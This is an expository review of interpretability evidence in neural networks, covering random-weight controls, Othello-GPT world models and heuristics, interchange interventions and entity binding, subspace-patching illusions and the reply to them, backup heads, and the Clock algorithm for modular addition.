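A simpler control is to run the whole analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content of the pictures. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise give about 50 false positives.

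The paper reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this with some success. A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations. The probe's success is harder to attribute to chance, because even a model with random weights preserves some information about which words are in the sentence.

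*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends formally testing the null hypothesis that the same analysis would do as well on the same architecture with random weights. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also choose a narrower null, such as a network with only one block reset or an earlier training checkpoint, to find out where or when the information arose. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. Passing the test shows that training made the variable easier to read, but it doesn't show that the network computes with it.

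### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to support that stronger claim uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs far from where it was played, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

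Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. It received only the names of squares, not a board or the rules. The top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time for a version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 5.17% of the time for one trained on about 112,000 human championship games. Memorised games can't explain the 0.01% error rate. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

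They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For the network trained on random games, linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with at least 25% for the untrained network. That gap makes it unlikely that the probe was reconstructing the board by itself, since it had the same list of moves in both cases.

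To test whether the board was only a by-product, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, and then let the network finish. If the network uses the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. They counted illegal moves among the top predictions plus legal moves that were missing. The average was 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game could produce, it was 0.06 against 2.59. This is strong evidence that the predictions depend on something very like a board, though edited activations may be unlike any that the network normally has. (Interchange interventions avoid part of this problem by transplanting activations from real inputs.)

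The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" (held by the opponent) or "empty". These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for the linear probes for colour.

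A disc that is "mine" is black when black is to move and white when white is to move. Colour is therefore an XOR of ownership and turn, which a linear probe can't compute even if the activations encode both. A researcher who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding a probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. The predictions had 0.10 errors per position with this intervention and 2.72 without it. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also fits the relative code.

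The network should work out the board before the legal moves, but Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game it sometimes had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. This became more common towards the end, and it also happened when they looked only for the squares that made each move legal. Yet edits to the board still controlled the predictions in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. The researchers suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves. When few squares are empty, a rough rule about a square's surroundings may be enough.

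Other language models seem to encode the board too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found very similar board features across them. This makes it less likely that the board encoding is specific to one network, but reveals little about how any of the models computes it.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT can't literally update the board after every move, as a person following a game would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board at the previous move, because that board is ready only in the later layers, too late for the early layers at the next position to use.

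*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and colleagues, 2024), an interim report on the version trained on random games, proposes that the network combines many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One such rule shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when A4 is played while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is wrong if B4 or C4 is really "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. In many games, the network's reading of a square changed back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if it were adding up unreliable clues.

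The report also examined how the network gets from the board to legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from the move's square has the right pattern, and Othello has 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns making one move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Switching off such a neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. In the last layer, switching the neurons off instead raised the probability by 15%.

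These findings favour local rules over a single mechanism that serves the whole board. The two accounts make different predictions:

| | One shared rule for flipping discs | Many local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rare positions | As accurate as common ones, because the same rule applies | More errors where training seldom exercised the rules, or where several misfire together |
| The same pattern elsewhere on the board | Same result | Can be right in one place and wrong in another |
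| Individual neurons | Some do the same job for every square | Each responds to a few patterns around particular squares |
| Switching off one neuron | Changes predictions across the board | Mainly changes the prediction for one square |

The neurons match the right-hand column, but a reader's comment under the report argues that a general algorithm would look the same if a network ran it in parallel. A computer program that checks for legal moves performs a long series of local checks, and the loop that generates them is visible only in its source code. A transformer has to run those checks in parallel, so it may need separate neurons for each square even if they all follow the same rule.

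One rule generates all 1,036 patterns: a line runs from any square, in any direction, past one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. From a corner, the line can run in three directions and trap one to six discs in each, which gives 18 patterns. A network that detected every pattern correctly would be applying the rules of Othello exactly, however local its neurons were. A later project, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes how discs flip with a similar template, which specifies a square, a direction and a number of discs.

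The A4 rule is better called a heuristic because it is sometimes wrong. Studying the network's behavior in rare positions should therefore be more informative than studying its neurons. The report suggests that the network's occasional illegal moves may come from unusual cases that its rules handle badly, but leaves this for future work. Symmetry would allow a sharper test. Rotating the Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged, so every legal game has a rotated twin. If the network consistently failed in one game and succeeded in its twin, it would be hard to argue that it had learned one rule for the whole board.

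### Testing the model through its continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of Connect-4 to show that making legal next moves is weak evidence that a network tracks a state. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of states, although it records nothing about the board. Two states may also allow the same next moves, and their legal moves may differ only many moves later.

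They therefore test longer continuations, in settings with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%. In the compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check that the model allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, they take histories that lead to different states and find the shortest continuations that are valid after one and invalid after the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

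They trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, either shortest routes between two points or random walks, and also tested the two original versions of Othello-GPT:

| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
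| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Older tests did not detect these differences. Both Manhattan models in the table almost always chose a legal next turn, and linear probes identified the current intersection from their activations at least 91% of the time.

The compression test is strict, because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. A network that imitates good players may also give a legal but foolish move a probability near the 1% threshold, so a small change in that probability could make it look as if the network had confused two boards. But a separate test that doesn't use the threshold gave a consistent result. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the network's moves at random with other legal ones and let it continue, the version trained on championship games completed only 5% of games legally, while the version trained on random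 games completed 97%.

The same test resembles the rare-position test for local rules, especially when the replacement is the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. The random-game version still completed 96% to 99% of games, which is evidence against crude heuristics that work only in familiar play. However, the standard errors were one or two percentage points, too large to detect a small increase in mistakes in a network that normally makes one illegal prediction in 10,000.

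### Testing the model on new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network relies on the supposed state when it learns a new task. In their inductive-bias probe, they assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises by state should give the same answer for two histories that lead to the same state, and should often give different answers when the states differ. They score each property from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

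One transformer learned to predict legal Othello moves before starting a new task, while another started the new task from random weights. They scored about the same for treating identical boards alike (0.703 and 0.708), but the pretrained transformer was worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843). It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves, which suggests that it had kept little beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

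In their main example, a transformer learned to predict planetary orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

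This is good evidence that accurate orbit prediction doesn't require a reusable version of Newtonian mechanics. The Othello scores are harder to interpret. The test used only positions from the first ten moves, and it assigned random labels to whole boards, which are unrelated to individual squares. A network that stores squares separately may treat similar boards similarly, which is sensible in most tasks but lowers its score here. When the new task was a natural function of the board, such as which player had more discs, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy with earlier training, compared with 75.4% when it started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better inductive-bias scores tended to do better on such tasks.

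### Whether the two descriptions conflict

Othello-GPT can have a world model and also be a collection of heuristics, because the first claim is about what the network represents and the second is about how it computes that representation. Li and colleagues tested for a world model in the sense of a board representation that the network's predictions depend on, and local rules are one way to compute such a representation. The evidence supports both claims for the version trained on random games.

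The board-state and heuristics explanations become rivals when "world model" means something stronger. If it means that the network applies one shared rule to every square, the local neurons count against it, though they don't exclude a general rule implemented in parallel. If it means a state that the network will reuse for any new task, the inductive-bias results count against it. If it means that the network keeps an accurate board after any legal sequence of moves, the random-game version of Othello-GPT comes close, but the championship version falls further short. In the championship version, even the best nonlinear probe misreads about 9% of squares, or six on a full board, and a few unexpected moves are enough to make the network predict illegal moves.

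## Evidence from interventions: tracking state and binding entities

The experiments on Othello-GPT edited its activations directly, but researchers can also replace them with activations from a run on another real input. These interchange interventions can distinguish rival mechanisms if the mechanisms would produce different outputs after the swap.

### How an interchange intervention works

Suppose a network adds three numbers correctly. Someone proposes that it adds the first two, holds their sum in a certain group of units and then adds the third. The test runs as follows:

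1. Run the network on a source input, say 4 + 5 + 7, and record the activations of those units.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 1 + 2 + 3. When the computation reaches those units, overwrite their activations with the recorded ones and let the network finish.
3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. It takes the sum of the first two numbers from the source, which is 9, and the third number from the base, so it predicts 12.
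4. Check whether the network's output is 12.

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of swaps whose result the algorithm predicts correctly. They don't need to know how the units encode the number 9, because running the network on the source input produces the encoding.

A rival proposal might be that the same units hold the sum of the last two numbers. It predicts 1 + 12 = 13, so this pair of inputs distinguishes the two proposals. If the source is 4 + 5 + 6, however, the first proposal predicts 9 + 3 and the rival predicts 1 + 11, which both equal 12. A researcher who used only pairs like this could find an IIA of 100% for both proposals. Researchers therefore have to choose pairs for which the candidate algorithms predict different outputs after the swap. They also need to know how often an algorithm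 predicts no change. If it predicts no change for half the pairs, units that have no effect on the output will score 50%.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims that are falsifiable and reproducible. Swaps make a claim falsifiable, because an output that differs from the prediction counts against the claim.

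A wrong algorithm can reach an IIA of 100% because the test compares only final outputs. In a comparison of such methods on the Alignment Forum, Erik points out that an algorithm can contain invented steps that never affect the output. If a network's output never changes, an algorithm with that same output will pass whatever its steps are. And if researchers put no limit on the alignment map, many incompatible algorithms can reach a perfect score.

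Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a related test called causal scrubbing, which makes only swaps that should change nothing if the proposal is right. For example, the first two numbers add up to 3 in both 1 + 2 + 3 and 0 + 3 + 8. If the units hold that sum, moving their activations from the second run into the first leaves the output at 6. If they hold the sum of the last two numbers, the output becomes 1 + 11 = 12.

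In the full version of causal scrubbing, researchers first redraw the network as a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copy of each part, so that they can feed different inputs into different paths. The method compares the average output before and after the swaps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Erik thinks some explanations probably pass causal scrubbing but fail the IIA test, and that others do the reverse.

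### Tracking a sequence of rearrangements

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) used swaps to compare four algorithms for tracking a changing state. In the task, a network reads a sequence of permutations, which are instructions for rearranging a row of objects, and must report the current order after each one. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120.

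A sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer. A parallel algorithm finishes in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. An associative algorithm combines neighbouring permutations into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. This works because the grouping does not change the result: $a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$.

The fourth candidate, the parity-associative algorithm, first uses a shortcut to find the parity of the final order. Every permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and it is even or odd depending on the number of swaps. The parity of the final order depends only on how many odd permutations the sequence contains, which a transformer can count in a few layers. The algorithm then works out everything else about the order associatively.

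To tell these algorithms apart, Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence and ran the network on the result. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to a later one, and measured how much the output moved back towards the original answer. The shortest restored stretch that recovers the answer shows how far information about the first permutation has travelled by that layer.

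In the associative algorithm, for instance, position 2 holds the product of the first two permutations after one layer. After two layers position 4 holds the product of the first four, and after three layers position 8 holds the product of all eight. For a sequence of eight permutations, the idealised algorithms predict that the researcher must restore this many positions:

| Algorithm | At the input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
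|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel, finishing in one layer | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, if the change keeps the parity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Parity-associative, if the change reverses the parity | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row assumes that the network computes parity in its first layer. After that layer, the final position contains the wrong parity, so restoring earlier positions can bring back only the rest of the answer. The choice of inputs also matters, because changes that keep the parity can't separate the associative algorithm from the parity-associative one, and changes that reverse it can't separate the parity-associative algorithm from the parallel one.

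The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models of various sizes on sequences of 100 permutations. In most experiments they started from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Most of the trained networks fell into two groups. In one group, the results matched the associative algorithm whether the change kept or reversed the parity. In the other, they matched it only when the change kept the parity. When the change reversed the parity, the wrong parity had reached the final position by about layers 3 to 5, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts. Training runs that differed only in the order of the training data could end up in different groups.

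The researchers found no evidence of the sequential or the parallel algorithm. The sequential one was already implausible because this Pythia model has only 12 layers and learned to track sequences of about 100 steps. Combining permutations in groups that double in size takes only seven layers for a sequence that long, because $2^7$ is 128.

Other evidence supported the same classification of the networks. Linear probes could read the parity from early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only from the final layer of the associative networks, or not at all. One parity-associative network had an attention head that favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in a comparable associative network did so at more than about 3%. On sequences longer than those in training, the associative networks began to get the parity and the full order wrong at the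 same length, while the parity-associative networks kept getting the parity right for longer.

Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a network learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm, but they learned the parity-associative one if they were first trained to predict parity alone. This is good support for the role of parity, because the explanation fits the finished networks and also correctly predicts an effect of training.

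The researchers describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. The restored activations show how far information has spread, so any algorithm that gathers information from stretches that double in length would produce the associative pattern, whatever it computes within them. The parity-associative algorithm also does not specify how the network represents anything other than parity. In the networks trained on three objects, the six orders formed three pairs, each with one even and one odd order, but the pairings varied between networks.

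### Retrieving who has what

Each of these networks seemed to rely on one main mechanism. Swaps are harder to interpret when a network uses several at once, as language models apparently do when tracking who has what.

A model that reads "Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup" must link, or bind, each name to an item before it can answer a question about Bob. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compared three ways to retrieve the answer. A positional mechanism uses Bob's position in the second clause to return the item from that clause. A lexical mechanism uses the name "Bob" to retrieve the item bound to it. A reflexive mechanism follows a stored pointer back to the word "cup" in the text.

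The reflexive mechanism takes a seemingly roundabout route because transformers of this kind can attend only to earlier text. The position of "cup" can store the information that Bob came before it, which helps to answer "What does Bob have?", but the position of "Bob" can't store anything about the cup, which comes later. To answer "Who has the cup?", the model can instead store a pointer to "Bob" at the position of "cup", retrieve it when the question mentions the cup, and follow it back to the name.

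To see how swaps could separate these mechanisms, take "Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup. What does Bob have?" as the base prompt. The normal answer is "cup". Just before the model looks up the answer, we replace its state at the end of the prompt with its state at the same point in a source prompt. The mechanisms then predict these answers:

| Source prompt | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
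| Ann has the pen, Bob has the cup. What does Ann have? | pen | pen | pen |
| Bob has the cup, Ann has the pen. What does Ann have? | cup | pen | pen |
| Ann has the cup, Bob has the pen. What does Ann have? | pen | pen | cup |
| Bob has the pen, Ann has the cup. What does Ann have? | cup | pen | cup |

In the bottom row, for example, Ann is in the second clause of the source, so the positional mechanism returns the second item in the base prompt, the cup. The lexical mechanism returns Ann's item in the base prompt, the pen. The reflexive mechanism points to "cup" because that is the source's own answer.

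The prompt in the top row differs from the base only in its question, and it can't separate any of the mechanisms. No single row can separate all three, because there are only two possible answers. Across all four rows, each mechanism produces a different pattern of answers, as long as only one mechanism is active.

Now suppose the model gives whichever answer most of the three mechanisms produce. Its answers will be pen, pen, pen and cup. Each mechanism on its own predicts three of these four answers correctly, so each has an IIA of 75%. A researcher who tested only the positional mechanism would conclude that it is mostly right, and would probably attribute the other 25% to noise.

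With four people, a single pair of prompts can distinguish all three mechanisms. In an example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is about Tim. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is about Ann. After the swap, the positional mechanism predicts jam, the lexical one ale and the reflexive one pie. If the swap has no effect, the answer stays tea.

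The researchers tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, mainly on prompts with 20 such clauses. If they made the swap even one layer too late, the model had usually already retrieved the source's answer and repeated it. They therefore looked for the last layer in each model at which this did not happen.

The positional mechanism determined almost all the answers when it pointed to the first or last clause, but only about 20% when it pointed to the middle of the list. Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from clauses close to the one that the positional mechanism pointed to. The model seemed to encode the positions of middle clauses only imprecisely, and it relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms there. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the question asked for the last entity in a clause,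 and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when it asked for the first, as one would expect in a model that attends only to earlier tokens.

These results explain why earlier studies favoured the positional mechanism. In a list of two clauses, each is either first or last, and a list of three has only one in the middle. Some of those studies also tested only questions about the last entity in a clause. Others used lists of seven clauses, where the positional mechanism predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Longer lists also contain more text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the short ones with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 clauses. The results barely changed, which suggests that the number of clauses is the cause.

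### How well a mixture fits

To describe the mixture, the researchers predicted a score for the entity in each clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,N(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i = i_R].$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on that clause's position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ can differ from clause to clause.

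They fitted this model to the smallest Gemma model's answers on one task and tested it on held-out combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. Its predictions scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. A purely positional model scored 0.44, worse than giving every entity the same probability, which scored 0.50.

That contrast makes the positional mechanism look worse than it is. The purely positional model puts all its probability on one entity, so it does badly even when the answer comes from an adjacent clause. The bell curve alone scored 0.69, 0.84 and 0.74 when the question asked for the first, middle and last entity in a clause, respectively. The full model scored 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94, but it has 44 parameters, while the bell curve alone has four.

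Removing one mechanism at a time gives more persuasive evidence for the mixture. Without the lexical term, the score barely changed for questions about the first entity (0.94) but fell to 0.75 for questions about the last. Without the reflexive term, it fell to 0.69 for the first and only to 0.92 for the last. We would not expect this pattern if the mixture were better simply because it was more flexible.

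The mechanisms' signals seem to add up within a single run, although the averaged data alone can't show this. Each probability distribution is an average over 150 swaps, and averaging can create a mixture that no single case contains, as in the forgetting curves that Navarro and colleagues warned about. The model might therefore use one mechanism on some prompts and another on the rest. But when the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same entity as the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently answered with that entity. If it had been choosing one mechanism each time, it would still have made mistakes whenever it chose the blurred positional one.

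The reflexive mechanism always predicts the source prompt's own answer, so the swap might have carried over that answer rather than a pointer to it. To test this separately, the researchers used source prompts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base prompt. A copied answer would make the model say "cod", while a pointer would have nothing in the base prompt to refer to. The model did not say "cod", which supports the pointer explanation.

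The model might have had a mechanism that stopped it from naming things the prompt didn't mention. As a control for this rival explanation, the researchers repeated the swap one layer later, after the model had retrieved its answer. This time it did say "cod", so no such mechanism was blocking the word.

### Swaps that work through an unused pathway

An interchange intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. Networks often spread a variable across many units that also do other jobs, so researchers may want to swap only part of a layer's state. They choose a direction $v$, a list of numbers of length 1, and change the activations $h$ only along it:

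$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search trains the direction $v$ until swaps along it change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a direction can work even if the network never uses it to carry the variable. Their simplest example is a network with three internal units that copies its input. For an input $x$, the units hold $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is

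$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0, but changing it would affect the output.

With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping $h_3$ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping $h_1$ alone or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1, but swapping along the direction halfway between them, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes it. The base and source differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The units then hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

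This swap works exactly as well as swapping $h_3$, but it uses the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, a pathway the network never uses on its own. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the first two units carry the input.

Real transformers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, each MLP layer has 3,072 internal units but outputs only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the units' activation space therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and a training procedure can use any of these that vary with the input.

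Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small normally completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses the order of the two names to determine which one to repeat, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then swapped states between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

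The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. At 100% the two logits are equal, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher. The final column gives the IIA, which here is how often the model switched to the wrong name.

| What was swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
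| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

If the MLP carried the order of the names, swapping the whole of it should have had at least some effect in the right direction. Instead, it slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The trained direction in the MLP also lost most of its effect without the part that later layers can't read. By contrast, the direction in the residual stream passed both checks. (Its disconnected part is harder to define, so the researchers used the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

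They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of control, and the direction in the MLP fails it.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They judge an explanation by how well it lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour through interventions. If a swap along some direction reliably has the predicted effect, they see this result as a discovery about how the network spreads information across units. Inputs naturally cause some variation that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will usually include some of that variation.

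They support this with the three-unit example. The direction of $h_3$ alone is (0, 0, 1), which nobody considers illusory. The output depends on $2h_2 + h_3$, so this direction splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Using only the first part in the swap from 5 to 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The check would therefore reject a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept.

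But the result depends on how we scale the effective part. The formula for swaps requires a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we stretch it to length 1, the swap gives 5 again, so $h_3$ passes. The suspicious direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, then passes too, because its effective part points the same way as $h_3$'s. The check can't separate the two in a network this small, whichever scaling we use. It may still be useful in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions rather than one.

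Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small example are partly arbitrary. If we rotate the axes used to describe the three units, the suspicious direction can become the one that carries the signal. They argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are different parts of the network.

The other main objection is to how they measured success. Wu and colleagues see an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these sentences right and their own studies of other tasks have reached about 85%. They also show that the reduction in preference can mislead. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half, but the model's answer stays the same.

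Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal. A component that removes half the preference can't change the answer alone, but three such components together could. This is a fair reason to look at logits when testing a single component, but it doesn't make the direction in the MLP a convincing success by the standard the method's users normally apply.

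Factual recall is the more worrying case, because there the swaps did change answers. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made it complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce the other answer in that pair. They recommend training a direction on many examples and testing it on others.

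The two sides are partly answering different questions. A direction that works through a dormant pathway can still be useful for controlling a network, but an explanation of the capacity has to describe what the network does without intervention. The failed swap of the whole MLP is strong evidence that this MLP doesn't normally carry the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues' checks are therefore worth running when comparing rival mechanisms, even if the IIA is high.

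### Components that hide each other's roles

Interventions can also miss a component that matters. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head had an IIA of 0% for the order of the names, which on its own would suggest that the layer had no role. But a direction in the combined output of that layer's attention reached about 48%. The two heads that earlier work had identified as the most important reached less than 20% together.

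Another problem with ablation is self-repair, in which later components can make up for the loss. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that normally inactive backups in large language models can make an important component look unimportant. GPT-2 Small also has backups: certain heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and other heads, called backup name movers, can do much the same job.

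A constructed example shows how this hides a component's role. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right name. Head B comes later and adds nothing if the name is already there, but adds 2.5 if it is missing. A rival explanation is that A adds only 0.5 and B does nothing at all. The two explanations predict these losses in the logit:

| Intervention | A has a backup | A does little |
|---|---:|---:|
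| Switch off A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Switch off B | 0 | 0 |
| Switch off both | 3 | 0.5 |
| Switch off A and hold B at its normal activation | 3 | 0.5 |

The researcher can separate the explanations by switching off both heads at once, but not by switching off one at a time, however many sentences are tested. Similarly, silencing both halves of the mouse's motor region revealed what silencing one half could not. Switching off A while holding B at its normal activation also separates the explanations, and it shows how much A contributes when the model is running normally.

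An interchange intervention on A may avoid the problem because it replaces the right name with another, so B still has a name to read. A backup that reacts only to a missing name will then stay inactive. But Makelov and colleagues note that a backup might also react to a changed value, so a swap could fail even though it targets the right place.

Researchers usually don't know in advance which components back each other up. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so testing every pair would take 10,296 joint ablations, and even these could miss a head with two backups.

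## Evidence from weights and formulas: two ways to add on a circle

With a very small network, researchers can write a formula for every logit that a proposed algorithm would produce, compare it with the network's logits on all possible inputs, and trace the calculation through the weights. They often use modular addition for this work. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1.

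In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers, $a$ and $b$, modulo 59. Each number ranges from 0 to 58, so there are 3,481 possible inputs. The networks learned from 80% of them, and the researchers kept only the networks that got all the others right. They argued that these equally accurate networks used at least two different algorithms.

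### The Clock algorithm

Neel Nanda and colleagues had described the first algorithm earlier in 2023. They found that a transformer trained on modular addition represented the numbers as points on circles. On one circle, the number $a$ has the embedding $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$, $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. If $k$ is 1, the numbers go round the circle in order. If $k$ is 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before. A network typically uses several circles with different frequencies.

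The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, as we do when we move the hour hand on by three hours. The network has only the sines and cosines of the angles, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

Every term is a product of something that depends on $a$ and something that depends on $b$. Attention can compute such products because it multiplies the content of one position by a weight that can depend on another position.

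The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by how closely its direction on the circle matches the direction of the sum:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of the modulus, so the logit is 1, its highest possible value.

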